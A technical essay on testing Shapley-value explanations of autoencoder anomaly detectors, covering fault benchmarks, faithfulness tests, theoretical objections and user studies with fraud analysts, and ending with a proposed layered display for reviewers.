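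The right answer here is the pair of fields, department and amount. Copying a large amount into a small order from department A produces the same flagged order as copying department A into a large order from B, so no explanation could identify which field someone changed.

A suitable criterion is therefore that every field in the broken relation appears near the top of the list. With 20 fields and a broken relation between two of them, a random ordering puts at least one of the two in the top three 28% of the time, but both only 1.6% of the time. Counting either field as a hit would therefore make almost any method look good. The Shapley ranking should also beat the plain list of errors, which requires no extra computation.

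Planted faults are limited to those someone thinks to plant. A benchmark from October 2026 goes further by causing failures in real equipment. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) ran clusters of storage servers under a constant workload for 18 hours at a time and recorded 171 measurements every minute. They disconnected disks, cut off or slowed down servers, and killed storage processes, for periods from one minute to over nine hours. The resulting 215 time series have labels for when each failure happened and which measurements belong to the targeted components.

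They test 18 detectors, take the best one trained only on normal data and the best one trained without that restriction, and check whether the measurements' contributions to the anomaly score identify the right components. They score this with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). A correct measurement at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total. If only one measurement is correct and it ranks third, the NDCG is 0.5.

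The labels cover only the components that the experimenters targeted. Stanzione and colleagues note that a server failure heavily influences measurements across the entire system, and those other measurements are abnormal too. An accurate explanation of the anomaly score could attribute much of it to them, which the benchmark would count as an error. A method may therefore score low on this benchmark because it explains the detector's output accurately but doesn't isolate the root cause.

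Technicians' fault labels can show whether a method selects the right features, but they are little help in judging whether it divides the credit among them correctly. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) compared three methods on faults that technicians had labelled in ventilation units and in an aircraft. The technicians found it impractical to say how much each relevant measurement mattered, so the study weighted all of these measurements equally. On the aircraft data, the average attribution error was 6.0% for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference record to the flagged one. It was 7.4% for SHAP and 12.8% for LIME.

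### Replacing the listed features

If the fields at the top of an explanation caused the high score, replacing them with more normal values should lower the score. This test needs no labels, so an analyst can run it on real anomalies. The score should fall more than it does after replacing the same number of random fields or the fields with the largest errors. These comparisons are necessary because random fields did almost as well as the explanation's top fields in Antwarg and colleagues' test on credit-card fraud.

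However, a record can have a low score without being normal. Suppose we replace all three columns of the flagged order with their averages. The record becomes (0.5; 0.5, 0.5), a half-large order placed half by each department. The order network reproduces it perfectly, so the error falls from 3 to 0. Any explanation that listed all three columns would therefore get full marks on this test, even though the replacement makes the order meaningless.

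It can also fail a correct explanation, as it did earlier when both attributes of the flagged order took their reconstructed values.

One remedy is to accept only replacements that produce a realistic record. The analyst looks for a normal record that matches the flagged one on every field outside the explanation, and copies the explanation's fields from it. For the flagged order, changing the amount to match normal orders from A is enough. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* takes a related approach, using similar normal states as the baseline on the grounds that existing methods often rely on unrealistic changes. With 20 fields, there may be no normal record that matches on all the others, and the analyst then has to use the nearest one. The resulting record should still pass a separate plausibility test, such as a second detector of a different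 type.

### Adding a noise feature

An analyst can also add a column of random numbers, retrain the network, and see how much credit the column gets. Antwarg and colleagues used this test to compare SHAP with LIME.

For an autoencoder, "little credit" needs a definition, because the network has to reconstruct the noise as well. Suppose the noise z is independent of everything else, with mean μ and variance σ². The best the network can do is return μ every time, assuming that its narrow layer has no room for z. The noise column's Shapley value for the total error is then

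$$\phi_z=(z-\mu)^2-\sigma^2 .$$

If z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this ranges from about −0.08 to +0.17. It averages zero over normal records but can be nonzero for any one of them. Such a value would be harmless in a record with a total error of 3, but it could put the noise at the top of the list if the total error were 0.2.

A nonzero SHAP value for the noise would be correct, because the noise did raise the score. The flaw is in the score, which counts the noise. The test is stricter at component level, where the noise should get zero for every component except its own. The explanation passes if the noise's values are within sampling error of zero for the other components and close to the value given by the formula for the total.

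Passing this test is still only weak evidence that an explanation is right. Exact marginal Shapley values always give zero to an input that the output doesn't depend on, so the test mostly checks the sampling and whether the network has learned to ignore the noise. Independent noise is also the easiest kind of irrelevant feature to recognise. It is harder to recognise a column like dA, which mirrors a column that the order network uses, even though the network ignores dA itself.

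*ChaosMining* (2024) offers test data of this kind, with formulas, images and sounds that mix predictive features with irrelevant ones. It also finds that networks identify predictive features better when those features stay in the same position. A noise test is therefore probably easier on a table with fixed columns than on a recording, where a fault can occur at any moment.

### Comparisons from 2026

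*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these checks, known faults and replacement, using 7,562 ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer. Training used 4,327 normal recordings, and testing used the other 3,235, of which 105 captured a broken, stuck or unevenly thick board. Each recording became a grid of 80 frequency bands by about 400 time steps.

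They compared a standard autoencoder with a masked one. In masked training, the network receives a recording with 30% of the grid hidden in small patches and learns to fill in the hidden parts. It can't copy those parts from the input, so it has to use the context.

Six methods then explained each network's mean squared error, so the explanations are instance-level. One was GradSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients at points between the recording and random baselines. The others were a plain map of the errors, saliency maps (the gradient of the error with respect to each input), SmoothGrad (the average of these gradients over noisy copies of the recording), Integrated Gradients, and Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions.

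To check whether the explanations highlighted the right moments, the researchers marked the audible faults in 46 recordings, using expert listening and the spectrograms. They summed each explanation over frequency, kept the highest peaks, and compared these with the marked seconds. The F-score combines the share of marked seconds that contained a peak with the share of peaks that fell inside marked seconds.

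| | Standard autoencoder | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, single run (AUC) | 0.916 | 0.902 |
| Detection, mean of five seeds (AUC) | 0.885 ± 0.032 | 0.864 ± 0.048 |
| Best F-score | 0.55 (error map) | 0.63 (saliency map) |

The masked network had the higher F-score with all six methods. It detected slightly fewer faults, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. So how the autoencoder is trained can affect an explanation as much as the choice of explainer, which is easy to overlook when comparing explainers on one fixed network.

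For the replacement test, Elrashid and colleagues substituted the network's own reconstruction for the highlighted parts and measured how far the error fell:

$$FF=\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\text{error after replacement}}{\text{original error}},\,0\Big).$$

The masked network again did better with every method, and its plain error map was the most faithful explanation at the stricter thresholds. GradSHAP and Integrated Gradients were more faithful than the saliency map and SmoothGrad but less precise about the timing. Grad-CAM did worst overall.

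This is a poor result for Shapley values, but the faithfulness test favours the error map. If the network reproduces its own output nearly unchanged, replacing a region removes roughly that region's share of the error, and the error map selects the regions with the largest shares. The formula also hides replacements that increased the error, because it counts them as zero.

The F-scores avoid that bias and are better evidence, but they only measure timing, since the frequencies are removed before the comparison. The researchers also left out recordings whose faults they could not hear clearly, and only two of the 46 contain a broken board. The study supports trying the error map before anything more elaborate, at least for finding when something went wrong.

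An explanation can also be compared with one from a detector that supplies its own. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) introduces WAND, a detector that projects the data onto many random directions and onto each feature's own axis. A record scores highly if it lies far outside the usual range along some of these directions. Those directions explain the score, because their largest coordinates show which features are involved. This is useful in the order example, where neither column is unusual by itself but amount − dB is 0 for both normal orders and 1 for the flagged one.

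On 47 public datasets, WAND had the best average rank among 17 detectors, with detection accuracy similar to the others. Diop also reports that, on anomalies with known causes, WAND's explanations were more accurate than those of SHAP, LIME and ECOD (a detector that scores each feature separately). They also did better in tests that delete or insert the highlighted features, and needed far fewer evaluations of the detector.

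These results are more useful for choosing a detector than for explaining an existing autoencoder, because WAND's directions explain WAND's score, not the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The tests with known causes are stronger evidence than deletion and insertion, which can create records that never occur.

### Objections to Shapley attributions

All these checks assume that a correctly computed Shapley value is worth having. Several researchers doubt it.

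Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the game doesn't suit the purposes people use it for. They say that the Shapley value has mathematical properties one may not want in an explanation, and that the results fall short of what people expect explanations to do. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

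The order network supports part of the mathematical case, because the conditional rule credits a column the network never uses and the marginal rule runs the network on orders from two departments at once. But an autoencoder's error with a stated background is arguably close to the kind of narrow setting that Kumar and colleagues would allow. The values divide a specific quantity, the gap between this record's error and the average error of known records, and joint players prevent the impossible combinations of departments.

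This reply works better for the sum of the Shapley values than for how that sum is divided among the inputs. Anomalies are often pairs of input values that are fine separately but wrong together, which one number per input can't show. The objection is therefore more serious for instance-level explanations, such as the flagged order's even split, than for component-level ones.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and credit to an irrelevant one. Under the paper's logical definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it loses the guarantee. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant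 features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a detector that gives every large order a score of 1, small orders from A a score of 4 and small orders from B a score of 0. The background contains one order of each kind, so the baseline is 1.5. Now take a large order from B. Its size alone guarantees the score of 1, and the department makes no difference. But the Shapley values are

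$$\phi_{\text{amount}}=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{department}}=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5 .$$

The amount determines the score but gets no credit, while the department gets all of it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the Shapley formula counts sets of features that an explanation should not consider. In this example, the department's credit comes from the case where we know the department but not the amount.

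A defender of Shapley values can say that they have a different purpose, which is to measure how far each piece of information moves the expected score. Learning that an order comes from B does lower that score. The amount's value of zero is an average of −0.5 and +0.5, and it depends on the background. If the order is compared only with other orders from B, the amount gets +0.5 and the department gets 0. It is also unclear how often real detectors behave like this, and *A Refutation* leaves the distribution of such functions to later research.

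I would take the defence no further, because people do read a value of zero as "this didn't matter", and the example shows that this reading is unsafe even when the calculation is exact. Reconstructed values and errors vary continuously, so a few fields rarely guarantee them exactly. An alarm is a yes-or-no prediction about the whole record, so the objection applies most directly at instance level. The remedy there is also simple. We can keep the listed fields fixed, fill in the rest from normal records, and count how often the alarm stays on. For the flagged order, if any error above 1 raises the alarm, the alarm stays on half the time with the amount fixed and every time with both attributes fixed.

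In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for classes of models as rich as neural networks, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at common tasks. These include describing how the model behaves near a record, finding spurious features, and working out what to change to get a different result. Completeness and linearity correspond to the efficiency and additivity axioms, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

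Two detectors can have identical Shapley values and still respond in opposite ways to the same change in an order, as the order network shows. If the amount a can be any number from 0 to 1, the total error for orders from A is 3a², so lowering the flagged order's amount from 1 to 0.9 reduces the error from 3 to 2.43. A second detector adds 10a(1 − a) to the score of every order. The extra term is zero at 0 and at 1, the only amounts in the record and the background, so both attributes keep their Shapley value of 1.5. But lowering the amount to 0.9 now raises the score from 3 to 3.33.

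The theorem shows that Shapley values are not guaranteed to answer questions other than how to divide the total. They may still divide it correctly, and they can sometimes answer other questions too. If the network is linear, for example, dividing an input's Shapley value for a reconstructed component by the input's distance from its background average gives the input's weight, which predicts the effect of a small change. The total error is a curved function of the inputs even then, so the objection applies more strongly to instance-level explanations, although it also applies to component-level explanations of a non-linear network.

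Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because repeated evaluations of the model can then do better than many complex attribution methods. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether a smaller amount would have cleared an order can lower the amount, run the network again and look at the score.

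## Which level of detail reviewers can use

A correct explanation can still be useless to a reviewer deciding whether a flagged record needs action. Testing whether it helps requires studies with reviewers, and hardly any of these involve autoencoders. Most researchers have tested explanations of models that return a single output, such as a fraud score. Their results show how much a list of Shapley values helps a reviewer, but provide only indirect evidence about how detailed that list should be.

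### Four experts and 114 warranty claims

Antwarg and colleagues came closest to testing component-level explanations on real reviewers. They worked with a car manufacturer that wanted to find fraud and human error in its warranty costs. Its experts had previously relied on rule-based reports. The researchers ran an autoencoder on 15,000 claims with 1,000 features each, and it flagged 114 claims with unusually large reconstruction errors.

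For each flagged claim, the experts received the table of contributing features in red and offsetting features in blue. They used it alongside their existing system to decide whether the claim needed further inspection. Antwarg and colleagues then interviewed four of them. The experts reported that the table clearly indicated how to examine a claim, because they could start with the darkest red feature. It helped them more with complicated claims than with common, easy ones. After a day of getting used to the table, they were comfortable with it and satisfied with the explanations.

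Antwarg and colleagues add that the top one to three features were enough to explain the anomaly in over 85% of the claims, but they don't say who judged this or by what standard. The figure is still the study's most useful one for designing a display, because it suggests that a reviewer rarely needs a long list, even for a record with 1,000 features.

The study also had no comparison group. None of the experts reviewed claims with only a list of the largest errors, only one set of Shapley values for the total error, or no explanation. We therefore can't tell whether the component-level tables led to better or faster decisions, or whether the experts would have been just as happy with less detail.

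There is even less evidence that attributes are easier to understand than encoded columns. Müller and colleagues give this claim as their reason for RESHAPE, but they tested the method only by computation, and no later study seems to have tested the claim on auditors either. The claim is still plausible, because an auditor could easily misread the flagged order's column values.

### Accuracy and speed

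In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 people, mostly students, to do a simplified version of an analyst's job by deciding whether a classifier's alert was right.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged alerts about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on five features. They saw each of ten alerts first with the classifier's confidence score, then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% after, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. In a separate round, they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale at 4.74 without SHAP values and 4.81 with them.

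The second experiment, with 57 participants and 13 features, again found no significant difference in accuracy or effort. But it was less precise, and its data on speed were inconclusive. The SHAP values did affect what people paid attention to. For one alert, 11 of 29 participants who saw a large SHAP value for the student's absences mentioned the absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no SHAP values.

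Most people can look through 5 or 13 features without help, so these experiments did not test records with many features, where a summary should be most useful. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort only when there are many features, and propose repeating the test with more.

Two studies with professional fraud analysts come closer to real reviewing. The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), had three analysts review payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's fraud model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six of the model's 111 features in plain language, marking those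 that raised the fraud score in red and those that lowered it in green.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. The share of fraud was 15% instead of an artificial 50%, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. The main measure was the percentage of possible revenue that the retailer would lose to wrong decisions. In two placebo conditions, the "explanation" listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a timestamp.

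| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Time, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Time, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost, Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
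| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the first study, seeing the score made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy. But the difference between seeing the score with and without an explanation was not statistically significant. In the second study, the score made the analysts more accurate, and the explanations didn't improve accuracy further. Analysts did about as well with lists of random features as with real explanations.

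The explanations did slow the analysts down in the second study. SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision, but about 6 of those seconds come from a ten-minute penalty for every case the analysts passed on, so they seem to have spent about ten seconds longer on each review. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave the analysts more to consider but no new information. The differences in speed between the methods are less meaningful, because the analysts saw SHAP first and seem to have got better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on.

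Three analysts is a very small sample, but the retailer had no others. By a standard calculation, 500 reviews per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about seven percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets. They saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in unknown features. The interface was always the same, with a score, a bar chart and short written reasons.

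None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those with no explanation under the marginal rule and 0.99 times under the conditional rule, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the choice among the eight had no meaningful effect on review time, although the typical review took about 16% longer when the explanation compared each case with a record of zeros.

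An earlier medical study, which Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, had a more favourable result. Five anaesthetists became better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. However, the study compared this with having no model, so the predictions alone may have produced the whole gain.

All of these models return a single output, so no reviewer saw how one field affected the reconstruction of another. The studies give good reason to doubt that adding a list of important features to a score improves decisions, but they did not test whether showing a conflict between two fields would do better.

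### Confidence and satisfaction

Explanations have a clearer effect on reviewers' confidence in their decisions. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the data and the score. This rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, but only the last two increases were statistically significant. The analysts did not pass on fewer cases, even though more confident analysts would be expected to. Confidence and loss of revenue were both highest with LIME, but the loss was not significantly higher than with the score alone.

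The analysts rated random and irrelevant features much lower than real explanations, but they made about equally good decisions with either. Reviewers' ratings can therefore help identify a nonsensical display, but they are a poor guide to whether a sensible one improves decisions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that conditional Shapley values raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy. The odds of reporting higher confidence were about 1.6 times as high as with no explanation. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. Under the marginal rule, the increase in confidence was small and not significant, which is a further argument for using that rule with autoencoders.

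The background also affected how clear participants found an explanation. They were most likely to call explanations clear when the method drew each unknown feature independently. But independent draws can put unusual orders into the background, so the explanation participants find clearest may not use the best comparison. Comparisons with a record of zeros often confused participants. In the order example, such a record would be a small order from no department.

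Reviewers' satisfaction can also depend on how varied the explanations are. In Jesus and colleagues' study, analysts were least likely to agree that an explanation helped them decide faster when it came from LIME. Across all its explanations, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP used 89. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the repetition put the analysts off. Instance-level explanations of an autoencoder could have this problem if the same few fields usually have the largest errors.

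Auditors must also document and justify their decisions, and explanations can help them do so. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports an expert evaluation in which SHAP explanations of a single anomaly score improved confidence in decisions and the quality of documentation. Better documentation may be useful even if accuracy stays the same, but more confidence is not obviously a benefit.

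Not everyone likes SHAP charts, however. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law. Participants called a SHAP plot "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me", and one preferred written text to plots. Another thought that customers could use the explanation to see where to inquire further, even if they did not fully understand it. Showing reviewers where to inquire further is also a realistic aim for their first screen.

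### Evidence on the amount of detail

The fraud studies never varied the number of features on the screen, so the best evidence on detail comes from other settings.

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) examines how auditors respond to the specialists they often depend on to evaluate complex estimates. The study varied whether the specialist was a person or a computer system and how specific the explanation was, but it did not test Shapley values. With a less specific explanation, the auditors thought less deeply about the evidence, and their judgements showed signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's advice. This suggests that a very coarse explanation could lead auditors to dismiss a detector too easily, though relying on it more helps only when it is right.

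*MorphoSHAP* (2026) compares different units of explanation for images. In 976 trials, 43 participants saw only the parts of a picture that an explanation highlighted and had to guess what the picture showed. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, which uses geometric shapes as its units, and 85.6% and 81.6% of the time with two methods that divide the image into a hierarchy of regions. MorphoSHAP was also the fastest, with a median of 6.8 seconds, and participants chose it as the best explanation in 60% of trials.

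These results suggest that familiar units can help people, which is an assumption behind RESHAPE. The evidence is indirect, though, because guessing the content of a picture is very different from judging a payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance on such substitute tasks did not predict performance on a real one. Even on this task, the most popular explanation did not lead to the most accurate guesses. Participants scored 91.7% with Grad-CAM, which highlights areas of an image without dividing it into shapes.

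Oliveira e Silva and colleagues offer some evidence against very short explanations. Participants tended to be less confident when a few features had most of the credit, although concentrated explanations are commonly assumed to be easier to understand. However, the study varied how the credit was spread, not how many features were shown, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Shorter explanations may not always be better, but the result does not support showing reviewers hundreds of values.

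Researchers have also looked at whether to show explanations one at a time. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a study in which ten novices and ten experts worked with three types of explanation, either in sequence or all together. The study focuses on usability and satisfaction. Its three explanations address different questions about a model rather than giving increasing detail about one record. A direct test of showing detail on request would need to measure reviewers' decisions.

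### Coarse and fine displays

The main argument for a coarse display is that reviewers have little time. They can take in the three largest of 20 attribute values at a glance, but not a million component-level ones. Even six extra lines slowed the fraud analysts down, and the lost time adds up when a detector raises many false alarms. Lösse (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Financial Statement Fraud Detection*, notes that every false alarm creates manual work for auditors, and that auditors still rarely use such models to detect fraud.

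Attributes also match the way reviewers work. An auditor can compare a department or an amount with an invoice and use the same words in a working paper. There is little reason to show encoded columns instead, except to a data scientist looking for a fault in the network. Choosing between attributes and columns is therefore fairly easy, even without a user study.

Deciding how much component-level information to include is harder, because an instance-level explanation can leave out what makes a record odd. For example, the even split of the flagged order's total error would look the same if the amount and the department were each rare on their own.

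A component-level explanation shows that the two fields conflict, so the reviewer knows to ask whether department A ever places large orders and whether someone entered the wrong department. This may be the kind of new information that the fraud analysts' explanations lacked. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model used the same signals as the analysts, so a list of its most important features added little to what the analysts knew. A conflict between two of 20 fields is harder for a reviewer to notice than those signals were for the analysts.

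A more specific explanation can be more persuasive when it is wrong. If the autoencoder wrongly flags a large order from department A because its training data contained no legitimate ones, the explanation will still be detailed and convincing. Reviewers may also mistake the reconstructed values for corrections, or assume that every red feature raised the reconstruction error.

On balance, a coarse display seems better except for unusual combinations, where the case for fine detail is strongest. A display can serve both needs by starting with the attributes and showing the conflict between fields only for the worst errors. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, since nobody seems to have compared such a display with the alternatives.

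### Attributes first, details on request

The display has three layers, and the reviewer opens the third only when needed.

1. **Attributes.** Show the anomaly score, the average score of the background records, and the three attributes with the largest Shapley values for the total error. Treat each attribute as a joint player. Add up the remaining attributes in two lines, one for those that raised the score and one for those that lowered it, so that the numbers still add up without effects cancelling out of sight.
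2. **Largest errors.** For the two or three attributes with the worst reconstructions, show the recorded value, the reconstructed value and the other attributes that influenced the reconstruction most. Rank the attributes by their errors relative to their usual errors on normal records.
3. **Components.** On request, show the Shapley values for each reconstructed column, with attributes as the inputs. A data scientist checking the detector will need this layer more often than an auditor.

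The first layer should also state the background in words, such as "compared with 200 normal orders from all departments". Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell whether an amount is high for the department or for the whole company.

Three features are a rough starting point, based on the warranty claims, where one to three were usually enough. The fraud studies used six, which is a reasonable upper limit until someone tests the number.

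The order of the information also matters. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes a format that gives the model's output first, then the features in favour of it, then those against it. Each list starts with the most important feature. The format shows the mean beside each numerical value and, beside each category, how often it occurs in the background data. When two values form an unusual combination, this helps the reviewer see that neither is rare by itself.

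According to *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), a lay user may have less time to read an explanation, while a practitioner or data scientist may be willing to spend longer on it. If readers can open the details themselves, designers don't have to guess how much each reader wants.

In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the fraud analysts also said they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They wanted the interface to direct them to the relevant data so they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. For an autoencoder, the second layer could highlight the conflicting fields in the record and link to earlier cases with the same conflict.

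### The flagged order on the screen

For the large order from department A, the first layer would read:

A large order from department A has an anomaly score of 3.0. The comparison orders are two normal orders, a small one from A and a large one from B, and their average score is 0.0. The order's large amount and its department each add 1.5 to its score.

Both attributes have the same value, so the screen shouldn't suggest that one matters more. The frequencies already hint that the problem lies in the combination. The second layer makes this explicit:

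The largest mismatches are in the amount and the department. The amount is large in the order but small in the reconstruction, and the main influence on this mismatch is the department. The department is A in the order but B in the reconstruction, and the main influence here is the amount. The amount and the department do not fit together, whereas a small order from A or a large order from B would score 0. Either entry may be wrong, or the order may be a genuine exception. The reconstructed values are not suggested corrections.

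Software can produce the sentence about the mismatch when two fields have large errors and each is the main influence on the other's reconstruction. The statement about alternative orders comes from changing one field at a time and running the network again. This also checks the first sentence, because if neither change lowers the score, the software should leave out the claim that the two fields don't fit together.

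The warning about corrections is necessary because the reconstruction, a small order from B, is just as abnormal as the order itself.

A reviewer who asks for more detail would see the third layer:

| Reconstructed column | Recorded value | Average reconstruction | This order's reconstruction | Effect of amount | Effect of department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (0 = small, 1 = large) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
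| Department A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Department B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The effects in this table are changes in the reconstructed values, whereas the first layer divides the anomaly score. The column headings have to make this clear, or a reviewer may try to add the −0.5 and the +1.5.

For a record with 20 attributes, the second layer would show three mismatches with perhaps two influences each. The reviewer would then see six influences instead of the 400 values in a full attribute-by-attribute table. For an order with one unprecedented value, the second layer could show only that the value is rare if no other field had much influence on the mismatch.

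### Comparing the levels with reviewers

A fair test of these levels would give reviewers the same detector and the same kinds of cases, and change only the explanation. Six conditions cover the main questions:

- the anomaly score alone
- the score and a list of the fields with the largest errors, without Shapley values
- the score and the attributes' Shapley values for the total error
- the score and the worst reconstructed fields, each with its main influences
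- the three-layer display
- a placebo, which shows the explanation of a different record in the same format

The third and fourth conditions should have the same number of lines, perhaps six. Otherwise the amount of text, rather than the level of detail, could explain a difference between them. The list of errors matters because it often did well in the computational tests.

A short comprehension test can settle RESHAPE's claim, so encoded columns don't need a condition of their own. In the test, auditors would see explanations of the same records by column and by attribute, then say which field they would check first and why. If they answer equally well and equally fast with both, the claim is wrong.

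Each reviewer should use all six displays on different cases, in an order that varies between reviewers. Varying the order avoids the problem in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, where SHAP always came first. Each case should also appear in every condition, with different reviewers, so that no display is tested on easier cases than the others. The experts who reviewed warranty claims needed a day to adapt, so the results should exclude a practice period. Feedback during that period would also help, since fraud analysts normally learn from their mistakes at work.

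The cases should include single rare values, unusual combinations of common values, and normal records that the detector flagged by mistake. Researchers can plant the combinations as in the computational tests and keep only those that someone who knows the business agrees are wrong. Most cases should be false alarms if that is what reviewers normally see. The two fraud studies reached different conclusions about accuracy, perhaps partly because the first used an artificial 50% share of fraud.

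The main outcome should be the cost of wrong decisions, counting both missed anomalies and unnecessary investigations. The other outcomes need separate reports:

- whether the reviewer named the fields that conflict
- review time, and the share of cases passed to someone else
- confidence, separately for right and wrong decisions
- satisfaction, from a questionnaire after each display
- how often reviewers opened the third layer, and whether it changed their decision

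Such a test needs about 930 independent reviews in each of six conditions, or 5,580 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference from an accuracy of 82%. At one minute per review, that is 93 hours, or a little over nine hours for each of ten reviewers. If 15% of the cases are true anomalies, each condition has only about 140 of them, enough to detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share that reviewers catch. Detecting a smaller benefit for unusual combinations would require more cases or a higher share of anomalies, and a higher share could change how reviewers behave. The analysis should also allow for differences between reviewers and between cases, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' analysis does.

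The researchers should write down what they expect before they start. If the argument for fine detail is right, reviewers will catch more unusual combinations when they see which fields conflict than when they see the attribute list. For single rare values, the finer display will only take longer to read. If the finer display raises reviewers' confidence but not the number of correct decisions, they should get the attribute list.
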